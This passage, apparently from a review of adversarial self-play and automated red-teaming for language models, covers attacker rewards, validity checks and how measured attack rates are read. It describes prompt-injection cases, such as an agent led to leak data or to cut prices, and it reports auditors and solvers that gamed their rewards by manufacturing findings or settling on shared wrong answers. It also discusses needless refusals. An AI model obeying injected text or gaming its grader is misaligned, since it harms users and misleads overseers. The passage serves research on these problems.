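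Pahwa and colleagues compare their attacker's reward to Absolute Zero's, and note that a proposer there would earn nothing for a task that always defeats the solver. Their attacker can safely earn the maximum for an attack that always succeeds. The two cases differ in whether the other model can learn from failing every time, not in whether a correct answer exists. An exploit does prove that a correct verdict exists, but each of Wei and colleagues' valid bugs also has a repair, and they still penalise the bugs that the solver never fixes.

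Reviewers can learn even from a weakness they miss, because a confidence score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Before adjustments, a reviewer with confidence p in the correct verdict receives a reward of ½(1 − (1 − p)²). If two reviewers miss a weakness, one with p = 0.1 and the other with p = 0.4, their rewards are about 0.10 and 0.32, so training favours the one that was less wrong. The solver gets no such guidance when its program attempts a repair and fails the tests.

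The attacker also writes harmless changes and gets a higher reward if the reviewers wrongly flag them, so a reviewer cannot do well by rejecting everything. Pahwa and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on vulnerable changes and its accuracy on harmless ones. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Their 7-billion-parameter reviewer reached 64.8 per cent on four applications it had not trained on, compared with 59.3 per cent after ordinary training on security examples. The attacker therefore also produced useful training tasks, even though its reward was highest when every reviewer failed.

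### Misleading questions

Suppose a quiz asks in which year Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. He won only one, so any answer that names a year rests on a false premise. Another question asks how many people attended a village fair in 1783, for which no record survives. If only a correct and informative answer earns credit, a model may score zero on both. A search for low scores would rate the two questions equally. Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the model's score, is high for the first question but zero for the second, because nobody can answer the question about the fair.

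If "I don't know" earned full credit, the best achievable score would be the same for every trivia question. A model could also get full marks by never answering, just as a defender can be safe by always refusing. Trivia scored this way therefore has the same structure as safety, even though a wrong answer breaks no safety rule.

DUEL avoids both problems by asking about claims in pairs. The proposer writes a true claim about an image and a false claim that differs from the true one as little as possible. The solver has to accept the first and reject the second, so a solver that always gives the same verdict gets half of them right. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's, plus a bonus for keeping the two claims similar. The solver cannot affect the bonus, so including it in a zero-sum game does not change what the solver should do.

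This is an attacker's reward, but Qiu and colleagues argue that it produces a curriculum. They prove that, under their assumptions, when the solver improves, the proposer's best response is to make the two claims at least as similar as before. As long as the labels are correct and the image settles the question, every pair has a perfect response, so the pair with the lowest score is also the one with the largest regret. If the proposer chose a difference too small to see in the image, the pair would be unsolvable, like the sealed maze.

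### An injected instruction in a coding task

A coding agent might have to fix a bug in a project where one file contains an instruction to send private data to a stranger. If the agent fixes the bug and also sends the data, every test passes and the run counts as a success in the solve rate, even though the attack succeeded. If the agent ignores the instruction but can't fix the bug, the task was too hard, but the attack failed.

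Someone who thinks an attack is the same thing as a hard training task can reply that the task was badly defined. If success means fixing the bug without obeying the injected instruction, both outcomes are failures with positive regret. This definition is reasonable, and OpenAI's defenders earn reward on much the same basis. But an attacker that maximised this regret could look for harder bugs and leave out the injection. OpenAI prevents this by rewarding GPT-Red only if the attack achieves its own goal. In simpler scenarios, where the defender has to follow a single rule such as keeping a PIN secret, one side succeeds when the other fails, and OpenAI often uses symmetric rewards.

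A developer can separate failures caused by an attack from failures caused by the task's difficulty by running the same agent on the same task without the injection. This clean run serves the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist, which is to show what the agent could have achieved. In *FORK*, agents completed between 81.5 and 85.6 per cent of the clean tasks, depending on the guardrail. Under attack, they completed 58.1 per cent with the original guardrail and 64.1 per cent after its second update. Most of the failures under attack with the original guardrail were therefore due to the attacks, but at least 14 per cent of the tasks were too hard for the agents even without an attack.

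## How tasks and attacks are checked for validity

A generator that is rewarded when another model fails can earn that reward by exposing a real weakness or by producing a false failure, which reveals no weakness that matters. For example, it can wall off the goal of a maze, write a question that has no answer, or attach a wrong answer to a good question so that correct replies count as failures. An attacker can also produce false failures by sending gibberish or relying on a power that no real attacker has, such as rewriting the user's own instructions.

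A large share of the solver's failures can be false even if the generator rarely makes a faulty input. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks have wrong answer keys and the solver fails all of them, along with 10 per cent of the 980 sound tasks. About 17 per cent of its failures are then false. If the solver improves until it fails only 1 per cent of the sound tasks, two thirds of its failures are false, although the generator has not changed. A generator that learns from its rewards makes this worse, because faulty inputs are the most reliable way to make the solver fail.

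A proposer that gets no reward when the solver always fails has less incentive to write impossible tasks. But it can still be rewarded for a task with a wrong answer key if the solver sometimes matches that key. Attackers' rewards usually have no such limit, so attacks depend even more on a separate validity check.

### Checking a planted bug by running it

In Self-play SWE-RL, the bug-fixing system of Wei and colleagues, the proposer submits one set of changes that creates the bug and another that weakens the tests. It also supplies a list of test files, a script that runs them, and a program that reads the results. The system then makes seven checks:

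1. The listed test files all exist in the original project and include every file that the proposer weakened.
2. The proposer's program correctly converts the raw test output into a list of passes and failures.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes a minimum number of code files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Some of the failing tests pass again after the weakening, so the bug is at least partly hidden.
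7. Every changed file contributes to the bug.

The seventh check is inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing adds random faults to a program to see whether its tests detect them. The inverse version starts with the complete bug and repairs one file at a time. If the bug changes files A, B and C, the system restores only A and reruns the original tests. It then puts A's fault back and does the same for B and C. If restoring any one of the files doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the system rejects the whole bug. A proposer therefore cannot reach the minimum number of files by adding irrelevant changes.

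This check can also reject a genuine bug. If A and B each break the same tests, those tests still fail when only one is restored. This does little harm, since the proposer can write another bug. Accepting a false bug would be worse, because the solver would train on it.

The solver can also cheat by looking up the original code in the project's version history, so the system deletes that history before the solver starts.

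Together, the checks show that the bug breaks something and that a repair exists, but they do not screen for the random tests that would let a proposer control the solve rate.

### Proofs instead of tests

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. If the only test of a prime-checking program is whether it returns true for 3, a program that returns true only for 3 will pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs by mathematical proof. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program and the supporting steps of a proof, and Verus checks whether the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

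A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct answers and complete if it accepts every correct answer. Test suites are generally not sound. Verus is sound but not complete, and a theorem from 1953 implies that no general-purpose tool of this kind can be both. Verus may therefore reject some correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues train the solver only to imitate accepted programs and do not use an algorithm that would make it less likely to produce rejected ones.

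Verus also checks the specifications before the solver sees them. Only 47.7 per cent of the distinct specifications were valid. The solver could never succeed on the invalid ones, so removing this check did not hurt its training. However, removing it more than doubled the computation spent on attempts.

In this system, checking the solutions mattered much more than giving the proposer information about difficulty. On a set of 274 problems, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 65.6 per cent of attempts after the full training, but in only 31.8 per cent after training on all its solutions, right or wrong. Wilf and colleagues also averaged nine scores across three sets of problems. The average fell from 43.3 to 27.9 without the check on solutions, and to 40.9 when the proposer no longer received information about difficulty.

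A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The solver's answer is then correct under the specification, but the specification does not describe the intended task.

### Getting the answer from outside software

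*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn practical decisions, such as how to plan a supply chain, into equations that standard software can solve. The system, OPT-Zero, uses the model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a description of a problem, the equations, and code to solve them, and the solver receives only the description. Commercial optimisation software solves the proposer's equations to produce the answer key, which the model cannot influence afterwards in either role.

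The proposer's reward is

R = R_valid × R_correct × R_struct.

R_valid is 1 if the software finds a best solution and 0 otherwise, for example if the constraints contradict each other or profit can grow without limit. R_correct is lower if the proposer's code gives a different answer from the software's. R_struct is higher for problems whose constraints interact, and padding a problem with duplicates does not raise it.

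The software can check the equations but not whether the description matches them. If the description left out a constraint, a solver that read it correctly would get a different answer from the software's answer key, and the system would wrongly record a failure.

### Keeping attackers within their powers

The main test of an attack's validity is whether a real attacker could have made it. OpenAI found many ways for an attacker to cheat by editing parts of the defender's setup that an outsider could not reach. For instance, GPT-Red might control the text of one web page, but not how the search tool works or the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent.

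The training system prevents most of this by being the one to insert the attack. It may also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. Programs and language models then check the attack, and an invalid one receives zero reward.

Jailbreaks need two further filters. One rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

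OpenAI inspected examples of the checks' decisions and judged the checks highly effective, but does not give an error rate. Its graders do make mistakes. When OpenAI reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded only one successful attack, and human inspection showed that this was an error. The error therefore accounted for the model's entire measured failure rate, though it would matter little in a test where attacks often succeed.

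The table compares the four systems. The last column lists faults that the checks described above could miss.

| System | What a valid input must do | What checks it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL | Break tests that the original code passes | Running the tests | Tests that fail at random |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | State a well-formed specification | A formal verifier | Specifications that require too little |
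| OPT-Zero | Have a best solution | Optimisation software | Descriptions that do not match the equations |
| GPT-Red | Stay within the attacker's stated powers | Programs and language models | Invalid attacks that look legitimate to the checking model |

### When the solver votes on the answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's most common answer to each question as the answer key. It takes ten answers to each question and keeps the question for training if between three and seven of them match the most common one. Less agreement often means the question is ambiguous or badly posed, so this filter is also a rough check on validity. Without the filter, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

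R-Zero's filter also discards the questions on which the solver's answers agree most, where the majority vote is most likely to be right. The proposer's reward has the same drawback because it is highest when only half the answers agree. Both favor questions that are hard enough to be useful, but the answer key is least reliable for those questions.

Huang and colleagues compared the solver's chosen answers with those of stronger models. The table shows the share that matched GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate check, those of Google's Gemini. It also includes a variant in which a single network plays both roles. The mathematics score is the average on standard tests and was 42.6 before training.

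| Round | Match with GPT-4o | Match with Gemini | Mathematics score | Correct labels, single network | Mathematics score, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59 per cent of first-round questions correctly but only 47 per cent of third-round questions. Its successors' votes became less reliable over the same period. GPT-4o and Gemini can also be wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both measures fell steeply.

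Wrong labels do not fully explain why training eventually fails. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only about half its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6 per cent of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases. They think the single network did worse because a model is overconfident when it answers questions it wrote itself.

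Other systems that rely on voting have had similar problems. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06 per cent by the last of five rounds. Another method of checking answers also lost accuracy but remained much more accurate than voting.

A solver can also learn to win the vote without being right. *SeRL* (2025) describes a model that worked out the correct answer to a geometry question, (3, π/2), but gave 0 as its final answer. If every attempt ends in 0, the answers all match and each attempt gets the full reward. The model did this when the researchers removed a filter that excluded questions with very high or very low agreement between answers.

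Labels can improve during training. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of easy questions with known answers and gradually moves on to harder, unlabelled ones. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds. With correct answers to only 10 per cent of the data, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning that had answers to all of it. It selects questions from an existing collection, so it has no proposer rewarded for writing questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

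### Filtering the tasks or improving the reward

If a program can find the true answers, a developer can use it to decide which tasks enter the training data, what reward each attempt earns, or both. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests these uses separately. A single 4-billion-parameter model both writes short Python programs and predicts their output. A filter admits a program to the training data only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

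The solver's reward depends either on the program's true output or on agreement, the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the artificial language.

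| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's answer key | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Proposer's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

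The solver improved under every reward when the filter was on. Without the filter, it failed almost completely in Python, for two reasons. When agreement determined the reward, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy close to zero. When the true output determined the reward, the training data filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even a sensible prediction could count as wrong. Such programs cannot exist in the artificial language, where solvers with this reward stayed near their original level.

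Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward. Their experiment supports this for one small model and two kinds of task. The filter has to run every program, so it is itself a verifier. The result therefore shows that self-play can work without a verifier in the reward when a verifier still filters the data. R-Zero has no equivalent program to run.

Giving only the proposer access to the true answers could not replace the filter. In Python, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had this access than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer.

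They also weakened the filter so that it admitted a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. When it admitted 5 per cent of them, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test questions barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter admitted 20 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent when it admitted 40 per cent. Even then, a broader average that included other kinds of coding question was slightly above its starting level, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the collapse.

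Earlier researchers trained models on fixed sets of tasks and found that a verifier that got up to 15 per cent of labels wrong gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. According to Pu and colleagues, errors do more harm in self-play because faulty tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

Late in training, the strict filter let fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's programs into the training data. Loosening it did not help, even when the researchers waited 150 steps before letting 5 per cent of the bad programs through. They suggest occasionally bringing in outside tasks instead.

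### Auditors that manufactured findings

For many safety failures, no program can determine the correct answer. One example is alignment auditing, in which a model questions another model over many turns to find hidden or unintended behaviour. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes how Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained to do this.

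They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the results were when the auditor investigated ordinary production models. This measure came from Petri, an open-source system that gives an auditor scenarios and tools for probing a target. The other reward passed or failed the auditor on whether it found a behaviour planted in the target's instructions.

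The auditors learned to game both the concern score and the pass-or-fail grade by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang later grouped summaries of 81,000 investigations by strategy. Auditors trained on the concern score often pressed the target for a confession or failed outright, while those trained on pass or fail became aggressive and manipulative.

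An attacker is supposed to cause bad behaviour, so pressure is a legitimate method. An auditor has to find out what the target would do without pressure, so a confession obtained under pressure may be a false failure. The researchers knew what they had planted in the target, but the pass-or-fail reward shows that this knowledge is not enough to check an audit, because an auditor could reach the correct conclusion without finding any evidence for it.

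Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to game, probably because both investigations involve the same planted behaviour, so an auditor has to do better work than its rival rather than just report a problem.

Comparison alone did not prevent false alarms. If every target has a planted behaviour, an auditor is not penalised for always assuming there is one. Rosu and Wang therefore added targets with no planted behaviour, and found that these were necessary to keep false alarms rare. The harmless requests in Self-RedTeam serve a similar purpose.

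In the best version, harmless targets made up half of each training batch. After three passes through the data, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6. The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, even though realism was not a separate part of the reward. Most of its investigations had become controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the target's responses.

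The skills also transferred to AuditBench, a harder test whose targets had learned their hidden behaviour in training. Both models still scored far lower on realism than on the other two measures. This is a weakness because a target that detects an artificial scenario may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Searching for a judge's own mistakes

Another way to improve a judge is to attack it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this with REFORM, a method that uses a reward model's own scores to find responses it misjudges. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses that people have compared.

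Suppose people preferred response y₊ to response y₋. REFORM writes new versions, y₊′ and y₋′, that should still be good and bad respectively. It has found an error if

r(y₊′) < r(y₋) or r(y₊) < r(y₋′),

where r is the reward model's score. In the first case, a good response scores below a bad one. In the second, a bad response scores above a good one.

To write a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained to follow people's preferences. At each step, REFORM takes this model's most likely next words and mostly picks the one that the reward model scores lowest, adjusting the choice to keep the text coherent. To write a bad response with a high score, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and favours the highest-scoring words.

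The search can produce false failures. If it changes a good response too much, the response may become bad, and the low score would be correct. Limiting the search to words a well-behaved model would probably use reduces this risk but does not remove it. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether the new responses were still good or bad as intended. REFORM was more effective than random changes or prompts targeting particular features at finding misjudged good responses, but only roughly comparable at finding misjudged bad ones.

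To repair the reward model, REFORM creates new versions of the 5 per cent of training pairs that the model ranks most confidently, keeps the versions that expose an error, and adds them to the training data with the correct ranking. Pathmanathan and Huang then train a new reward model from scratch. On average, the new model was less easily misled by extra length, capital letters, repetition and misspelled harmful words, and it was as accurate as the original on ordinary responses.

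REFORM can correct a judge, but it needs a separate source of truth to decide which of the judge's scores are wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang used two language models trained on human preferences for this, with two further models as a check. They recommend having people do the checking instead, but avoided it because of the cost.

### Do tasks have verifiers and attacks have judges?

As in the examples so far, task generation commonly has mechanical checks while red-teaming has to rely on judges, but there are exceptions in both areas.

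| | A program can check the outcome | A judge has to assess the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Repairing a bug, proving a theorem | Answering an open-ended request |
| Attacks | Deleting a directory, revealing a PIN | Obtaining dangerous advice |

A program can check whether many prompt injections succeed, because they are meant to trigger an action it can detect. OpenAI also uses programs to score defenders that must follow a precise rule, such as always replacing certain text or answering in a fixed format.

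Open-ended tasks are harder to check. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue because neither has an unambiguous standard of correctness. Language Self-Play and eva use reward models for such requests, and their proposers can exploit these models just as an attacker can exploit a judge. *G-Zero* (2026) also applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the proposer and solver.

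A program that can check the outcome may not be able to check whether the input was worth generating. For example, a program can confirm that a file reached an outside server, but it takes judgement to decide whether a stranger would plausibly have written the email that caused it. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a proof but not whether the theorem is interesting, so Bailey and colleagues added a guide to score relevance and clarity.

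Checking looks more mechanical in task generation than in red-teaming, partly because researchers can choose tasks they can check automatically. *Absolute Zero* uses code because a program can verify the answers. Wei and colleagues leave written bug reports out of their self-play because they have no good automatic way to judge free-form text. Red-teamers have less choice, because a developer needs to know whether a model gives dangerous advice even if no program can recognise it.

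## What discovered failures measure, and what training on them repairs

A failure that passes its validity checks proves that the model has a weakness. It is poor evidence of how often users would run into that weakness, because the generator was searching for it. The failure rate in ordinary use and the success rate of an attacker both have the form

Σ P(x) f(x),

summed over all inputs x. Here f(x) is the probability that the model fails on x, and P(x) is the probability that x comes up. The model determines f, but whoever writes the inputs determines P.

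Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to half the questions of one rare kind and to no others. If one in 10,000 user questions is of that kind, users get one harmful reply per 20,000 questions. But an attacker that has learned to ask only that kind of question gets a harmful reply half the time. Similarly, Perez and colleagues' chatbot gave offensive replies more than ten times as often to a trained attacker as to an untrained one.

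For ordinary mistakes, a developer can estimate P from a sample of real requests. This doesn't work for attacks, because people who want to misuse a model will switch to whichever attack succeeds. A weakness can therefore matter a great deal even if nobody has exploited it yet.

### Test sets written to fool one model

By 2019, before anyone used language models as attackers, the best models scored so highly on standard tests of language understanding that the tests left little room to show progress. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) therefore had people write questions that a current model would get wrong. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. When a writer fooled the model, other people checked that the writer's answer was right. The researchers did this in three rounds, first against BERT and then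 against versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa.

BERT scored 0 per cent on the first round's test questions because the researchers had kept only questions that it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored about 48 per cent, which exaggerates its lead over BERT. On the second round, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored about 29 per cent and RoBERTa about 25 per cent, although RoBERTa was better on ordinary questions.

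Selection alone can produce such gaps. If two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, then on a test made of the first model's mistakes, the first model will score 0 per cent and the second 80 per cent.

Dynabench, a platform Facebook researchers launched in 2020, made this kind of collection continuous. It put current models online for people to fool, starting with four language tasks, so that the test could change as the models improved.

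In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that the standard tests had stopped being useful but thought collecting questions adversarially was the wrong remedy. They argued that a test built from a model's failures guarantees that current models do badly and obscures the abilities it is supposed to measure. They wanted better-designed tests with more questions, more reliable answers and more attention to social bias. Adversarial collection does not address those problems.

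Unreliable answers are a particular problem in adversarial tests. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that disagreements about such questions often reflect differences of judgement rather than clear mistakes. Suppose a careful person disagrees with the majority on 500 out of 10,000 questions. That person would score zero on a test made of those 500 questions, but the score would not show that they cannot read. Some researchers nevertheless cited models' low scores on adversarial tests as evidence that the models understood nothing, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

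*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested the problem with a program instead of human writers. It removed the easier questions from existing tests, using each of 18 models in turn to identify them. The ranking of the tested models could change depending on which model did the filtering, and a disproportionate share of the remaining questions were ones people disagreed on.

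The same caution applies to a saved collection of attacks. The collection can show a developer what to fix in the model it came from, but it is a poor basis for ranking that model against a rival, which may have different weaknesses that nobody has searched for.

### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI reports some of GPT-Red's results per scenario and others per attempt. The "contest" in the table is OpenAI's copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in material an agent reads. A direct injection is in a message to the model and is meant to override instructions with higher authority. GPT-5.6 Sol is a version of GPT-5.6.

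| Test | Target | Attacks that succeed | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, human attackers | GPT-5.1 | 13% | Scenario |
| Contest, GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | 84% | Scenario |
| Contest, GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Below 4% | Attempt |
| One class of direct injection | GPT-5.1 | Over 95% | Attempt |
| The same class | GPT-5.6 Sol | Below 10% | Attempt |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | Attempt |

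The first two rows compare GPT-Red with people on scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI also tried GPT-5.5, the model it had trained GPT-Red from. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could first try attacks on the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore probably comes from repeated testing, and the rest from its training. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack. The contest's scenarios were fixed in advance, so it could not measure the ability to think of new ones.

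In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation, according to OpenAI. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The result shows that the agent was vulnerable, but three goals against one agent are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

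GPT-Red also tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI ran GPT-Red three times and compared it with GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. An average over only the easier scenarios would have shown little of the difference between them.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered the class of direct injection in the table. On a saved set of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. This is a large improvement, although selection partly explains why the attacks succeeded so often against GPT-5.1, since a class of attack that rarely worked would not have become a test.

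The contest's 84 per cent figure is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the figure of below 4 per cent is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the two can't be compared directly. If each attempt had a 4 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 attempts per scenario would succeed in 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 per cent, of scenarios. OpenAI uses the same unit for every model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the success rate per attempt falls with each model. The test leaves out the protections that OpenAI builds around its models, so real attackers would have a harder time.

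### One failure in 2,000

The 0.05 per cent in the last row is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI had held out of training. It amounts to one success in 2,000 attempts. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.0005, the chance of at least one success is 5 per cent in 100 attempts, 39 per cent in 1,000, and 99 per cent in 10,000. An adversary who can automate attacks might well make 10,000 attempts, unless the developer notices and blocks them.

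Real attempts may not be independent, and the average does not show how the successes are distributed. Suppose there are 2,000 scenarios. In one extreme case, every attempt in every scenario has a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding. In the other, attacks always work in one scenario and never in the remaining 1,999. The average is 0.05 per cent in both cases, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts in a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is 39 per cent in the first case and 0.05 per cent in the second. An adversary who finds the one weak scenario can exploit it every time, so the second case is not necessarily safer.

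An uneven distribution like this lowers the chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario, but an attacker can raise it by learning from the target's responses and improving later attempts. The 39 per cent figure therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

A solver that failed only one task in 2,000 would be performing very well. A failed proof or program usually does little harm if a verifier rejects it, because the solver can try again. Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover made roughly 1,900 attempts for every target theorem. If each independent attempt at a hard theorem had only a 0.05 per cent chance of success, 1,900 attempts would still prove it 61 per cent of the time. But a defender must avoid even one serious failure, and if each independent attack had the same 0.05 per cent chance of causing one, 1,900 attacks would have a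 61 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Confirming that a failure rate is very low is also hard. If a model resists 100 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would resist all 100 about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.05 per cent with the same confidence, a developer would need about 6,000 attacks without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks from the same source.

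### What counts as a repair

When an attacker succeeds less often after training, the defender may have learned to resist attacks in general, or only those from that attacker. The figure of 0.05 per cent is consistent with either explanation, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red and the figure measures how well it resists further attacks from GPT-Red in environments new to the model.

Nasr and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many defences that withstand fixed attacks. For example, Rainbow Teaming's second search succeeded much more often against the repaired model than the held-back attacks had. A fixed benchmark can miss such weaknesses, so Self-RedTeam's gains against attackers that adapt are better evidence of a general repair than its gains on fixed prompts.

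OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks carried over to new settings. It left one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, out of the robustness training, along with all agentic coding, in which the model works on software with powerful tools. It also left out classes of attack that had worked before. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in the best case.

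Between 11 and nearly 50 per cent of the attacks therefore still worked, far more than 0.05 per cent. The tests were deliberately difficult, and some of the recorded failures may not be real, because OpenAI says its evaluations contain wrong labels, ambiguous cases and noisy rewards. Still, these results are more informative about new threats than the success rate on direct injections. They show that the training generalised but left many weaknesses in settings unlike those it covered.

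GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, according to results that OpenAI corrected for a grading error. It improved on Tensor Trust, a collection of direct injections that people wrote while playing an online game. But the people who wrote these attacks could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, so the tests cannot show what a determined person would achieve against it.

An attacker that trains against the repaired model is a harder test. Yin and colleagues' small attacker eventually learned to break two other versions of GPT-5.6 by training against them. This result is compatible with OpenAI's results for Sol, since the models and scenarios differ, but it shows why a developer should not treat one attacker's low success rate as a property of the model alone.

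It is also difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had robustness training but no attacks from a strong automated attacker, and the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's smaller self-play experiment is clearer evidence that trained attackers help, because it compared defenders that had faced different attackers. The ideal test would be to train GPT-5.6 with and without GPT-Red's attacks and then let a new attacker adapt to each version, but this would be very expensive at that scale.

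For a solver, the equivalent of a new attacker is a set of tasks that the proposer did not write. The gains from Self-play SWE-RL carried over to such tasks, in this case software issues that people had reported. In *Adversarial NLI*, where the proposers were human, training on the questions they wrote to fool the models also produced the best scores at the time on existing tests of language inference.

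In a large randomised study of question answering, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. A developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have missed the worse results on the other tests.

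### Costs that the attack success rate leaves out

OpenAI used general capability measures and dedicated refusal tests to check whether GPT-5.6 had become less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions. It gives no figures for these tests, so readers cannot judge how large a change the tests could have detected.

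Even a small rise in needless refusals could matter, because harmless documents are far more common than attacks. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents, of which 100 contain an injection. Training that reduces the attack success rate from 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent prevents about ten successful attacks. If it also makes the assistant wrongly reject one in 1,000 harmless documents, users get about 1,000 needless refusals. This may be worthwhile if a successful attack empties a bank account, but probably not if it only makes the assistant reply in the wrong language.

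Over-refusal can arise even if no reward ever favours refusing harmless requests. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning spreads traits that happen to accompany reward. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a single update, this is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z).

Here z measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability.

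For example, suppose a defender gives four replies equally often, and the first two are curt. An update changes the four probabilities to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so w is 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If z is 1 for a curt reply and 0 otherwise, the covariance of w and z is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The share of curt replies therefore rises from 50 to 70 per cent, whether or not the judge scores tone.

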